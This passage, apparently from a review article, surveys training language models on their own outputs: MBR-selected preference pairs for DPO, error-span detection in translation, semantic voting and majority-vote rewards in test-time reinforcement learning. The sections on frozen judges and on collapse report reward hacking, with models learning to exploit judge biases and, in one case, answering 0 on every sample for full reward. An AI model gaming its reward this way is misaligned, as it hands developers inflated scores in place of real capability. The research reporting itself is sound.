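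Four volunteers also compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training, on 60 AlpacaEval prompts. They preferred the trained model in 28 cases (46.7 percent) and the starting model in 6 (10.0 percent), and had no preference in the rest. A split this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 trials if the two models were equally good. The model trained on best-of-N pairs had 20 wins and 7 losses against the same starting model. The two results are too close to show which kind of pair is better, and the volunteers did not compare the two trained models directly.

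The training did little harm to other abilities. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, no score changed by more than one point. Open-ended writing improved most. In mathematics, the smaller model did not improve and the larger one got worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small share of mathematical training prompts, about one in a thousand. The judge may also have contributed, because selecting with it had helped less with mathematics than with writing. AlpacaEval has only about 26 mathematics questions, so the larger model's drop could also be due to chance.

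### What the rejected output adds

Wu and colleagues also ran the three rounds with supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone, using the 7-billion-parameter model. The resulting models scored 5.52, 6.75 and 6.48 on AlpacaEval after the three rounds, compared with 8.86 for DPO. The final MT-Bench score was 5.51, compared with 6.14 for DPO.

These results are close to those of the model fine-tuned on 12,000 UltraChat answers. Both models trained on the same number of answers, but here three-quarters of them were the model's own. The winners were therefore about as useful to imitate as GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, though imitating either brought little improvement. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's and fewer passes over the data, so these settings may explain some of the gap between them and DPO.

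A hypothetical case helps explain why the rejected output matters. Suppose a model includes a concrete example in 50 percent of its answers overall, in 60 percent of the best candidates, and in 40 percent of the worst. Fine-tuning on the best candidates raises the overall rate to 60 percent but no higher, because the model then matches its training data.

DPO learns from the pairs in which only one answer has an example. If the best and worst candidates are independent, only the best includes an example in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of pairs, and only the worst does in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. The odds in favour of an example are therefore 2.25 to 1. The ideal solution to the DPO problem raises these odds to the power of 1/β. With a β of 0.1, as in these experiments, that gives 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so nearly every answer would include an example. Real training stops long before that, but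 unlike imitation, DPO can take a model well beyond its own best candidates.

A later experiment found an even larger gap between the two kinds of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and then had it judge its own answers without a reference, a method called *self-rewarding*. This method uses best-of-N selection rather than MBR, but the rest of the loop is similar. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

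| Round | DPO on best and worst | Fine-tuning on the best only |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.73 | 8.73 |
| 1 | 13.29 | 9.04 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 8.82 |
| 4 | 19.92 | 6.63 |

Adding a rejected output helped little when the preferred answer came from an existing dataset. Wang and colleagues also tried such pairs, with the model's own worst candidate as the rejected answer, and the best score in four rounds was 9.82, hardly more than with fine-tuning on winners. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers an explanation. It proves that DPO comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred outputs when these are fixed in advance and the rejected ones come from the current model. The quality of the preferred outputs then limits how good the model can become. In the MBR loop, both outputs come from the latest model, so the preferred outputs can improve from round to round.

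The advantage of DPO has also appeared outside chat. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to describe in words what another model's internal activations represent. Fine-tuning on the preferred descriptions alone again brought only marginal gains, while DPO on the preference pairs brought much larger ones.

### Why the answers get longer

DPO can exaggerate any trait more common among the best candidates than the worst, including greater length. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on MBR pairs wrote longer answers after every round. The increase was small with best-of-N pairs or with fine-tuning on winners. This fits the selection results, in which MBR with Prometheus chose slightly longer answers than best-of-N.

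Wu and colleagues describe the longer answers as more detailed. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain those gains. The MT-Bench scores and the volunteers' preferences aren't adjusted, and may partly reflect a liking for longer answers.

Answers can become too long when training continues for several rounds. In an experiment in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), answers after three rounds of ordinary DPO were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. The length-adjusted win rate was 12 percent, far below the unadjusted rate. Adding a length penalty to training prevented most of the growth in length.

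One cause of longer answers is the reward that a DPO-trained model implicitly assigns to each text. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no relationship between this reward and length for texts like those in the training data, but for other texts, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in the reward. A model that drifts away from its training data can therefore start to favour length even if the original pairs did not. Sampling new candidates every round lets the judge mark down answers that have become too long, provided the judge doesn't itself favour long ones.

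### ROUGE and a general chat model as utility functions

Training on MBR pairs failed when Wu and colleagues replaced the judge with ROUGE-1. Two columns of ROUGE results appear to be swapped in the published table, which gives a 7-billion-parameter model an implausibly high 9.01 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The scores below are in the order that fits the other results.

| Training with ROUGE-1 | AlpacaEval 2.0, 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
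|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Round 1 | 4.66 | 7.65 | 5.61 | 5.98 |
| Round 2 | 5.83 | 9.01 | 5.78 | 6.06 |
| Round 3 | 5.42 | 8.31 | 5.67 | 5.91 |

All four scores fell in the third round, and the AlpacaEval score lost almost all of its earlier gains. Yet selecting with ROUGE had improved the chat models by 1.33 points on average. The difference may be because the loop also uses the lowest-ranked candidates. The candidate with the least word overlap may be a good answer in unusual words, and DPO then teaches the model to avoid it.

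ROUGE can produce useful pairs when the references are better. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. They then sampled five candidates per prompt, ranked them by comparing them with DeepSeek-V3's answers, and ran one round of DPO on the best and worst. With ROUGE, the AlpacaEval score rose from 53.9 to 56.4, and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 42.2 to 52.1. The failure in the MBR loop therefore seems to come from combining a crude metric with pseudo-references that are no better than the candidates.

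A better utility function still made a large difference. When the fine-tuned model acted as the judge and could see DeepSeek-V3's answers, training on the pairs it produced raised its AlpacaEval score to 73.1. Training on the pairs it produced without those answers gave a score of 67.5. This was a single round with outside references, so it doesn't test MBR, but it shows that a judge can produce better training pairs when it has a reference.

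The judge need not be a specialist. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with Prometheus as the judge and one with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.55 with Prometheus and to 7.52 with the chat model. They see this as a sign that models could improve themselves through MBR. But the chat model was Meta's finished version of the same base model, so it had already received far more training than the model it was judging.

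### Whether the gains can continue

In the main experiment, MT-Bench scores had nearly stopped rising by the third round, with gains of 0.03 and 0.02 points. AlpacaEval scores still rose by 1.64 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. Three rounds are too few to show where they would have levelled off.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that self-improvement without new information typically stops after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity. A likely reason is that the outputs become less varied, sometimes because the model settles on a wrong answer. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also reports a plateau. During training, the chance of finding a correct answer among a few samples rose, but among many samples it fell slightly, which suggests that the model had lost some of its rarer correct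 solutions.

As samples become more alike, preference pairs contain less information. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer, and the judge prefers the first kind. If 60 percent of samples are of the first kind, almost every batch of 12 contains both. If 90 percent are, 28 percent of batches contain only the first kind, and if 99 percent are, 89 percent of batches do. These batches still have a highest-scoring and a lowest-scoring answer, but the difference between their scores may be little more than noise in the judging.

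Wang and colleagues observed this loss of contrast over four rounds of self-rewarding. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. They also proved that the DPO update for a pair shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers become more similar. Some training signal remained, since the AlpacaEval score still rose by 2.4 points in the last round.

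Their remedy keeps using the original model's answers as rejected outputs whenever they score lower than the current model's worst answer. This raised the score after four rounds from 19.92 to 25.73. The same substitution would work with MBR pairs, but scoring 12 old candidates against 12 new ones would double the number of judge scores. The substitution also makes the two outputs differ more in ways unrelated to quality, and the model could learn those differences.

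The baseline in the DPO loss also matters. If each round uses the latest model as the baseline, nothing keeps the model close to the original, and small changes can add up. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary repeated DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.7 percent against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round, then fell to 23.4 percent in the third. Using an average of the earlier models as the baseline gave 31.6 percent in the third round, and using a weighted average with learned weights gave 38.8 percent.

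Prometheus was frozen in the MBR loop, so training could not make it a worse judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, found that self-rewarding improves a model only if its judgements are accurate enough, and that the accuracy needed depends on the model and the task. When they added errors to the judgements, the damage grew far less from round to round with a frozen judge than when the model being trained was also the judge. But a frozen judge also keeps its original biases, and the model can learn to exploit them further in each round. Guttmann and colleagues saw this in translation, where a third round of self-training raised COMET but lowered BLEURT.

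In theory, repeated training may never converge. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that repeated DPO can cycle if preferences do, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Expected utility can't produce such a cycle within one round, because it gives each candidate a single score. But the pseudo-references change between rounds, so the ranking of the same two answers could change too.

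Developers can test the model after each round and keep the best version. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* did this for up to six rounds, with gains shrinking and repetition within the outputs increasing. Reusing the first round's pairs does not replace drawing new samples. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* found no significant gain from more than one pass over the same pairs.

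### Tests on other models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full MBR training loop on chat models from 2025 or 2026. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) applied MBR to OLMo 2 13B on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but only to select answers. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) trained with DPO on the best and worst candidates, but the task was marking errors in translations.

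The self-rewarding experiments by Wang and colleagues cover the widest range of models, though all date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows each model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score before training and in its best round.

| Model | Before | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 19.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 35.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 21.53 |
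| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 25.48 |

The smallest model hardly improved, perhaps because it was too weak to judge its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B did better when a separate 13-billion-parameter model judged its answers than when it judged them itself, but a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference. Repeated training on a model's own best and worst answers works across several model families, but these experiments do not show how much MBR would add to it.

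Some recent commercial models use a continuous version of the same idea. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. During training, the current model generated two answers per prompt, and a reward model ranked them for DPO. The paper reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or DPO on a fixed set of pairs. With only two candidates, MBR would have little basis for choosing between them, because each would have the other as its only pseudo-reference.

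## Agreement among samples as a training signal in other tasks and in reinforcement learning

MBR selection needs only a way to compare two outputs, so it also works for outputs other than prose, such as a list of errors or the answer to a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning can use agreement among samples directly as the reward, although this may strengthen the model's mistakes.

### Marking errors in translations

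*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* applies MBR selection to language models that check translations. Each model reads a source text and its translation, marks the spans that contain errors, and labels each one as major or minor. For each translation, the researchers sampled up to 256 such sets of labelled spans and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references.

The standard way to compare two annotations is an F1 score based on which characters they mark. If the pseudo-reference marks no errors, F1 is 0 for every candidate that marks anything, whether one letter or the whole sentence. The researchers therefore designed *SoftF1*. It represents an annotation as a list v with one number per character: 1 inside a major error, 0.5 inside a minor one, and 0 elsewhere. For a translation of L characters, a candidate h and a pseudo-reference r,

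precision = 1 − |v_h − v_r| / (L + |v_h|)

recall = 1 − |v_h − v_r| / (L + |v_r|)

where the vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute values. SoftF1 combines the two in the same way as F1. Suppose a translation has 100 characters and the pseudo-reference marks no errors. A candidate that marks ten characters as a minor error has a SoftF1 of 0.95, and one that marks 60 characters as a major error has 0.49.

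The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on translations from a 2024 competition. The first two columns measure how well the annotations rank translation systems and individual translations, compared with human annotations. The last two measure overlap with the human annotations.

| Method | Ranking of systems | Ranking of translations | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.820 | 0.567 | 0.922 | 0.475 |
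| Most probable of 256 | 0.823 | 0.568 | 0.919 | 0.531 |
| Most frequent of 256 | 0.831 | 0.560 | 0.922 | 0.534 |
| MBR with SoftF1 | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.932 | 0.513 |
| After DPO, greedy decoding | 0.857 | 0.572 | 0.938 | 0.538 |

MBR used SoftF1 to select the annotations, and SoftF1 was also the metric for scoring them, so the rankings are better evidence. MBR's lead in the rankings is small. Using the human annotation to choose among the same candidates would have raised SoftF1 to 0.981, so the samples included much better annotations than the ones MBR selected.

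For the last row, the researchers trained the model with DPO on the best and worst annotations (the BW scheme) for each of about 100,000 translations. The trained model did at least as well with a single greedy output as MBR selection did with 256 candidates.

### Self-made annotations compared with human ones

That experiment didn't include a model trained on human annotations. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (Lyu, Song and Qu, 2026) added this comparison and repeated the training for up to three rounds. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, and about 193,000 translations from earlier competitions. In each round, the latest model produced 256 annotations per translation, and SoftF1 determined the best and worst.

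The experiments used three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning on the best annotation, DPO on the best and the worst, and *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which doesn't need pairs because it learns from single outputs labelled as good or bad. The comparison models were trained on human annotations of the same translations. For their DPO and KTO training, the human annotation was the good output and the original model's greedy output was the bad one.

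| Training | Ranking of systems | Ranking of translations | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 |
| Human annotations, fine-tuning | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 |
| Human annotations, DPO | 0.673 | 0.518 | 0.909 |
| Human annotations, KTO | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.910 |
| MBR, fine-tuning, round 1 | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.920 |
| MBR, fine-tuning, round 2 | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.939 |
| MBR, fine-tuning, round 3 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.939 |
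| MBR, DPO, round 1 | 0.843 | 0.569 | 0.928 |
| MBR, DPO, round 2 | 0.860 | 0.571 | 0.932 |
| MBR, DPO, round 3 | 0.849 | 0.572 | 0.933 |
| MBR, KTO, round 1 | 0.842 | 0.573 | 0.925 |
| MBR, KTO, round 2 | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 |
| MBR, KTO, round 3 | 0.850 | 0.571 | 0.939 |

After two rounds, all three kinds of MBR training ranked systems better than all three kinds of training on human annotations, and ranked individual translations about as well as the best kind of training on human annotations. Fine-tuning gives the fairest comparison, because pairing human annotations with model outputs worked badly for DPO. Human annotators disagree a lot on this task, so a consensus of 256 samples may be a more consistent target than one person's annotation.

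Fine-tuning on the winners worked about as well as DPO, unlike in the chat experiments, and Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning because it takes less computation. In the third round, the ranking of systems got worse with all three methods, and fine-tuning also lost 0.034 on individual translations. SoftF1 still held steady or rose, much as COMET did in the self-training by Guttmann and colleagues.

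Lyu and colleagues blame a loss of variety among the candidates. The variance of the utilities fell from 0.024 in the original model to 0.0017 after two rounds of fine-tuning and 0.00016 after two rounds of KTO, so choosing one candidate over another made little difference.

MBR training also made the model less severe in its error ratings. The original model marked about as many major errors as minor ones, while people marked 0.58 major errors for each minor one. After two rounds of KTO, the model's ratio was 0.63. It still marked too many errors, 35,600 compared with 24,500 in the human annotations.

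Avoiding human annotation took a lot of computation. The experiments ran almost continuously for ten weeks on 48 Nvidia H200 GPUs, and sampling the candidates took about 70 percent of that time.

### Semantic voting

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, use agreement to train models on translation and summarisation without a judge. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample 64 outputs per prompt and convert each into an embedding with a small model.
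2. Group the embeddings into clusters and keep only the largest cluster.
3. Score each output in it by its average similarity to the others in the cluster.
4. Train with DPO on the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring output.

Without the clustering step, semantic voting would be MBR selection with embedding similarity as the utility function, followed by training on BW pairs. With clustering, the winner is the most central output of the largest cluster rather than of the whole sample. In the earlier train-or-bus example, where MBR selection chose the noncommittal answer, semantic voting would choose a train answer if the clustering separated the three groups. The rejected output also comes from the largest cluster, so it is never a complete outlier. This protects good but unusual answers from rejection, but the model also isn't trained to avoid the worst outputs.

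Jiang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of making pairs. In self-judging, the model rated its own outputs on a five-point scale. In entropy minimization, the preferred output was the one the model was most certain about. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over translation from German, French, Russian and Spanish into English.

| Model | Before | Self-judging | Entropy minimization | Semantic voting |
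|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting was the only method that improved all six models, but the strongest model gained only 0.4 points, and nobody evaluated the outputs by hand. The comparison also provides little evidence about how the method compares with good judges, since models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had to judge their own outputs. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since making the pairs took 0.1 to 5 percent as long as with the other two methods.

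When Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected outputs, nearly all the models became worse than they were before training, so the ranking did contain information about quality. Without clustering, Llama 1B did worse, but Qwen 1.5B did as well or slightly better. Clustering seems useful mainly for weak models that produce many irrelevant outputs, and plain MBR selection may be enough for stronger models.

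### Majority votes as rewards

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards a solution if its final answer matches a known correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the correct answer with the model's own majority vote, which is MBR selection with exact matching. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. The model samples 64 solutions per question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Solutions with this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

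The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for the question from each solution's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. It then makes solutions with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. The labels change as the model changes, unlike those in a fixed set of preference pairs.

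Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 26.8 to 35.0 percent. The Qwen results warrant some caution because other research has found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

In one experiment on AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the initial labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". The model's wrong answers were so varied that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of the total. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong solutions therefore differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

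The 92 percent overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose ten solutions contain the wrong answer 36 twice, the right answer 42 once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The label is 36, and seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training makes only the two solutions that end in 36 more probable. *From the Inside Out* (2026) argues that such rewards push a model towards consistent answers whether or not they are correct. In its experiments, the majority answer's share of the samples grew much faster when the model was trained on votes than when it was trained on true answers.

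### Finer-grained rewards

A majority vote treats a narrow win like a unanimous one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, which makes two changes to TTRL. First, it weights each vote by the model's confidence, which is calculated from next-token probabilities and averaged within each reasoning step, then across steps. An answer with fewer votes can then win if the model gave it with enough confidence.

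Second, they divide the solutions into subgroups and label each one separately. To find each label, the program draws solutions at random from the whole batch, with replacement, and takes a weighted vote among them. If one answer is far ahead, every subgroup gets the same label. In a close vote, different subgroups can get different labels, so solutions with the runner-up answer also receive some reward. The program chooses the subgroup size by balancing agreement with the labels against variety among them.

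On four mathematics benchmarks, SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 62.2 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for TTRL. Three other models gained between 1.8 and 4.4 points over TTRL, and the method took about 10 percent more computation. The labels were still poor, with 30.7 percent correct for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 25.4 percent for TTRL.

A more direct way to grade the reward is to use expected utility, which is an answer's share of the votes when the utility is exact matching. The table shows both kinds of reward for the earlier example of ten samples that end in 42, 40 or 36.

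| Answer | Majority reward | After GRPO scaling | Vote-share reward | After GRPO scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.96 |
| 40 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.3 | −0.64 |
| 36 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −1.44 |

The graded reward discourages the runner-up less and the rarest answer more. That helps if 40 is correct and hurts if 36 is.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested an equivalent of this reward. They picked one solution at random and rewarded every solution with the same answer, which on average rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency. They then compared the resulting change to the model's weights with the change from training on true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. On Qwen3-1.7B, this reward scored 0.961 and the majority vote scored 0.997. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a graded reward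 is better because it keeps more information.

For free text, Jiang and colleagues used each output's average similarity to the others as the GRPO reward. This appears to be the closest published test of graded expected utility in reinforcement learning. Across four translation datasets, this reward was competitive on average with two others, but its results varied a lot between runs. Rewarding each output by the size of its cluster was much more stable. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a continuous score ranks many pairs of similar outputs wrongly, and training on consecutive pairs probably has the same weakness. Giving all outputs in a cluster the same reward avoids ranking them against each other.

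### When most samples share a wrong answer

Suppose a question has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over three samples picks the wrong answer 65 percent of the time, and a vote over 65 samples picks it about 95 percent of the time. Drawing more samples therefore makes the wrong label more likely.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a formula for what follows with three samples and a simple form of reinforcement learning. If p is the probability of one of the two answers, an update changes its log odds on average by

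η × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

where η is the step size. The change is positive whenever p is above one half. With a step size of 5, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 60 percent to 66, 73, 81, 87 and 91 percent over five updates. Had the correct answer started at 60 percent, it would have risen in exactly the same way. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, for any odd number of samples above one, an answer that starts below one half keeps losing probability.

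MBR preference pairs can do the same: in the example about Australia's capital, DPO would train the model to prefer Sydney to Canberra.

This analysis treats each question separately, but a real update combines many questions that share the same weights. Wilson and colleagues measured the effect in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the update made correct answers more likely for 82 percent of them. The wrong labels pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct ones pushed it in a common direction.

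Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues reversed about 30 percent of the rewards based on true answers. The direction of the update stayed the same when they chose those rewards at random, but its match with the correct direction fell to −0.13 when they chose them by solution length. A widespread misconception could have a similar effect, because it produces related errors on many questions.

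Training on true answers still worked better. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 updates, then tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on votes produced 90 percent of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on true answers did. But it raised the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5 percent. Like MBR distillation, training on votes mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by selection.

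### Collapse to a single answer

Longer training can produce much worse results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority-vote rewards. On two questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and one about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct result but then gave 0 as its final answer. All the samples did this, so they all got the full reward.

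*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on majority votes. Ding cites experiments from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) in which training was stable with up to 128 problems, but models consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more.

Ding's explanation for why more data causes the failure is that all the problems share some of the model's weights, including any that make a particular answer, such as 0, more likely everywhere. Training also strengthens the answer the model already prefers for each problem. With few problems, the model soon becomes confident about each one, and a slight general preference for 0 can no longer change its answers. With many problems, each gets a smaller share of the training, so the general preference has more time to grow.

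In Ding's simplified model, collapse occurs above a critical number of problems of about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[0.096 / F])

Here δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is its influence on each problem, and F is p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1) at the start of training. If the model starts with a probability of 0.7 for its preferred answers instead of 0.6, the critical number is about five times as high. If the starting probability is above 0.79, a small shared preference dies out regardless of the number of problems.

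Simulations matched these predictions. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding did not test the formula on a full-sized language model.

Ding's account is compatible with the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues found, because their runs lasted only about 20 updates. Even over nine of those updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. A model could therefore improve for some time before a shared error grew large enough to dominate.

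### Safeguards against shared errors

The simplest precaution is to stop training early or train on few problems, but a fall in accuracy is hard to notice without some correct answers to test against, because the reward keeps rising during a collapse.

Many proposed safeguards use evidence that is less likely to contain the same mistake. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting declined. *Co-RL* takes the labels from other models in a group. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check solutions, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

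*Dual Consensus* (2026) gets a second set of answers from the same model by temporarily training it away from its usual answers. It then chooses as the label the answer whose frequencies before and after this training have the highest harmonic mean. If a wrong answer falls from 60 to 10 percent while the right one rises from 40 to 50 percent, their harmonic means are 0.17 and 0.44, so the method chooses the right answer. If the wrong answer stays common enough after the training, it still becomes the label.

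Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make smaller DPO updates when the vote could easily have gone the other way. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It addresses chance errors from small samples but cannot detect a wrong answer that the model reliably prefers, which they note is generally impossible without outside information.

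Ding added a reward for variety in the answers across a batch. This stopped the small Transformer from giving the same answer to every input, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still fell.

### Agreement across languages

Translating a question also provides a second answer to compare with the first, but *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) treats agreement between languages as the goal itself. A model that knows its user is British may name Shakespeare when the user asks a question about literature in English, and Cervantes when the same user asks it in Spanish. Such questions often have no single correct answer, but the answer shouldn't depend on the language of the prompt.

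In one study, a model answered each multiple-choice question in eight languages, and its most common answer became the consensus if at least two languages shared it and no other answer tied with it. The consensus was the preferred output for DPO in every language. In each language, the rejected output was the model's own answer if it differed from the consensus, and otherwise usually a random alternative. Some questions were left out so that languages that often disagreed with the consensus wouldn't dominate the training.

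Resck and colleagues measured consistency on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training raised it from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. They note that a model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight languages is perfectly consistent. They therefore separately measured how well the answers suited the user, and found that training largely preserved this.
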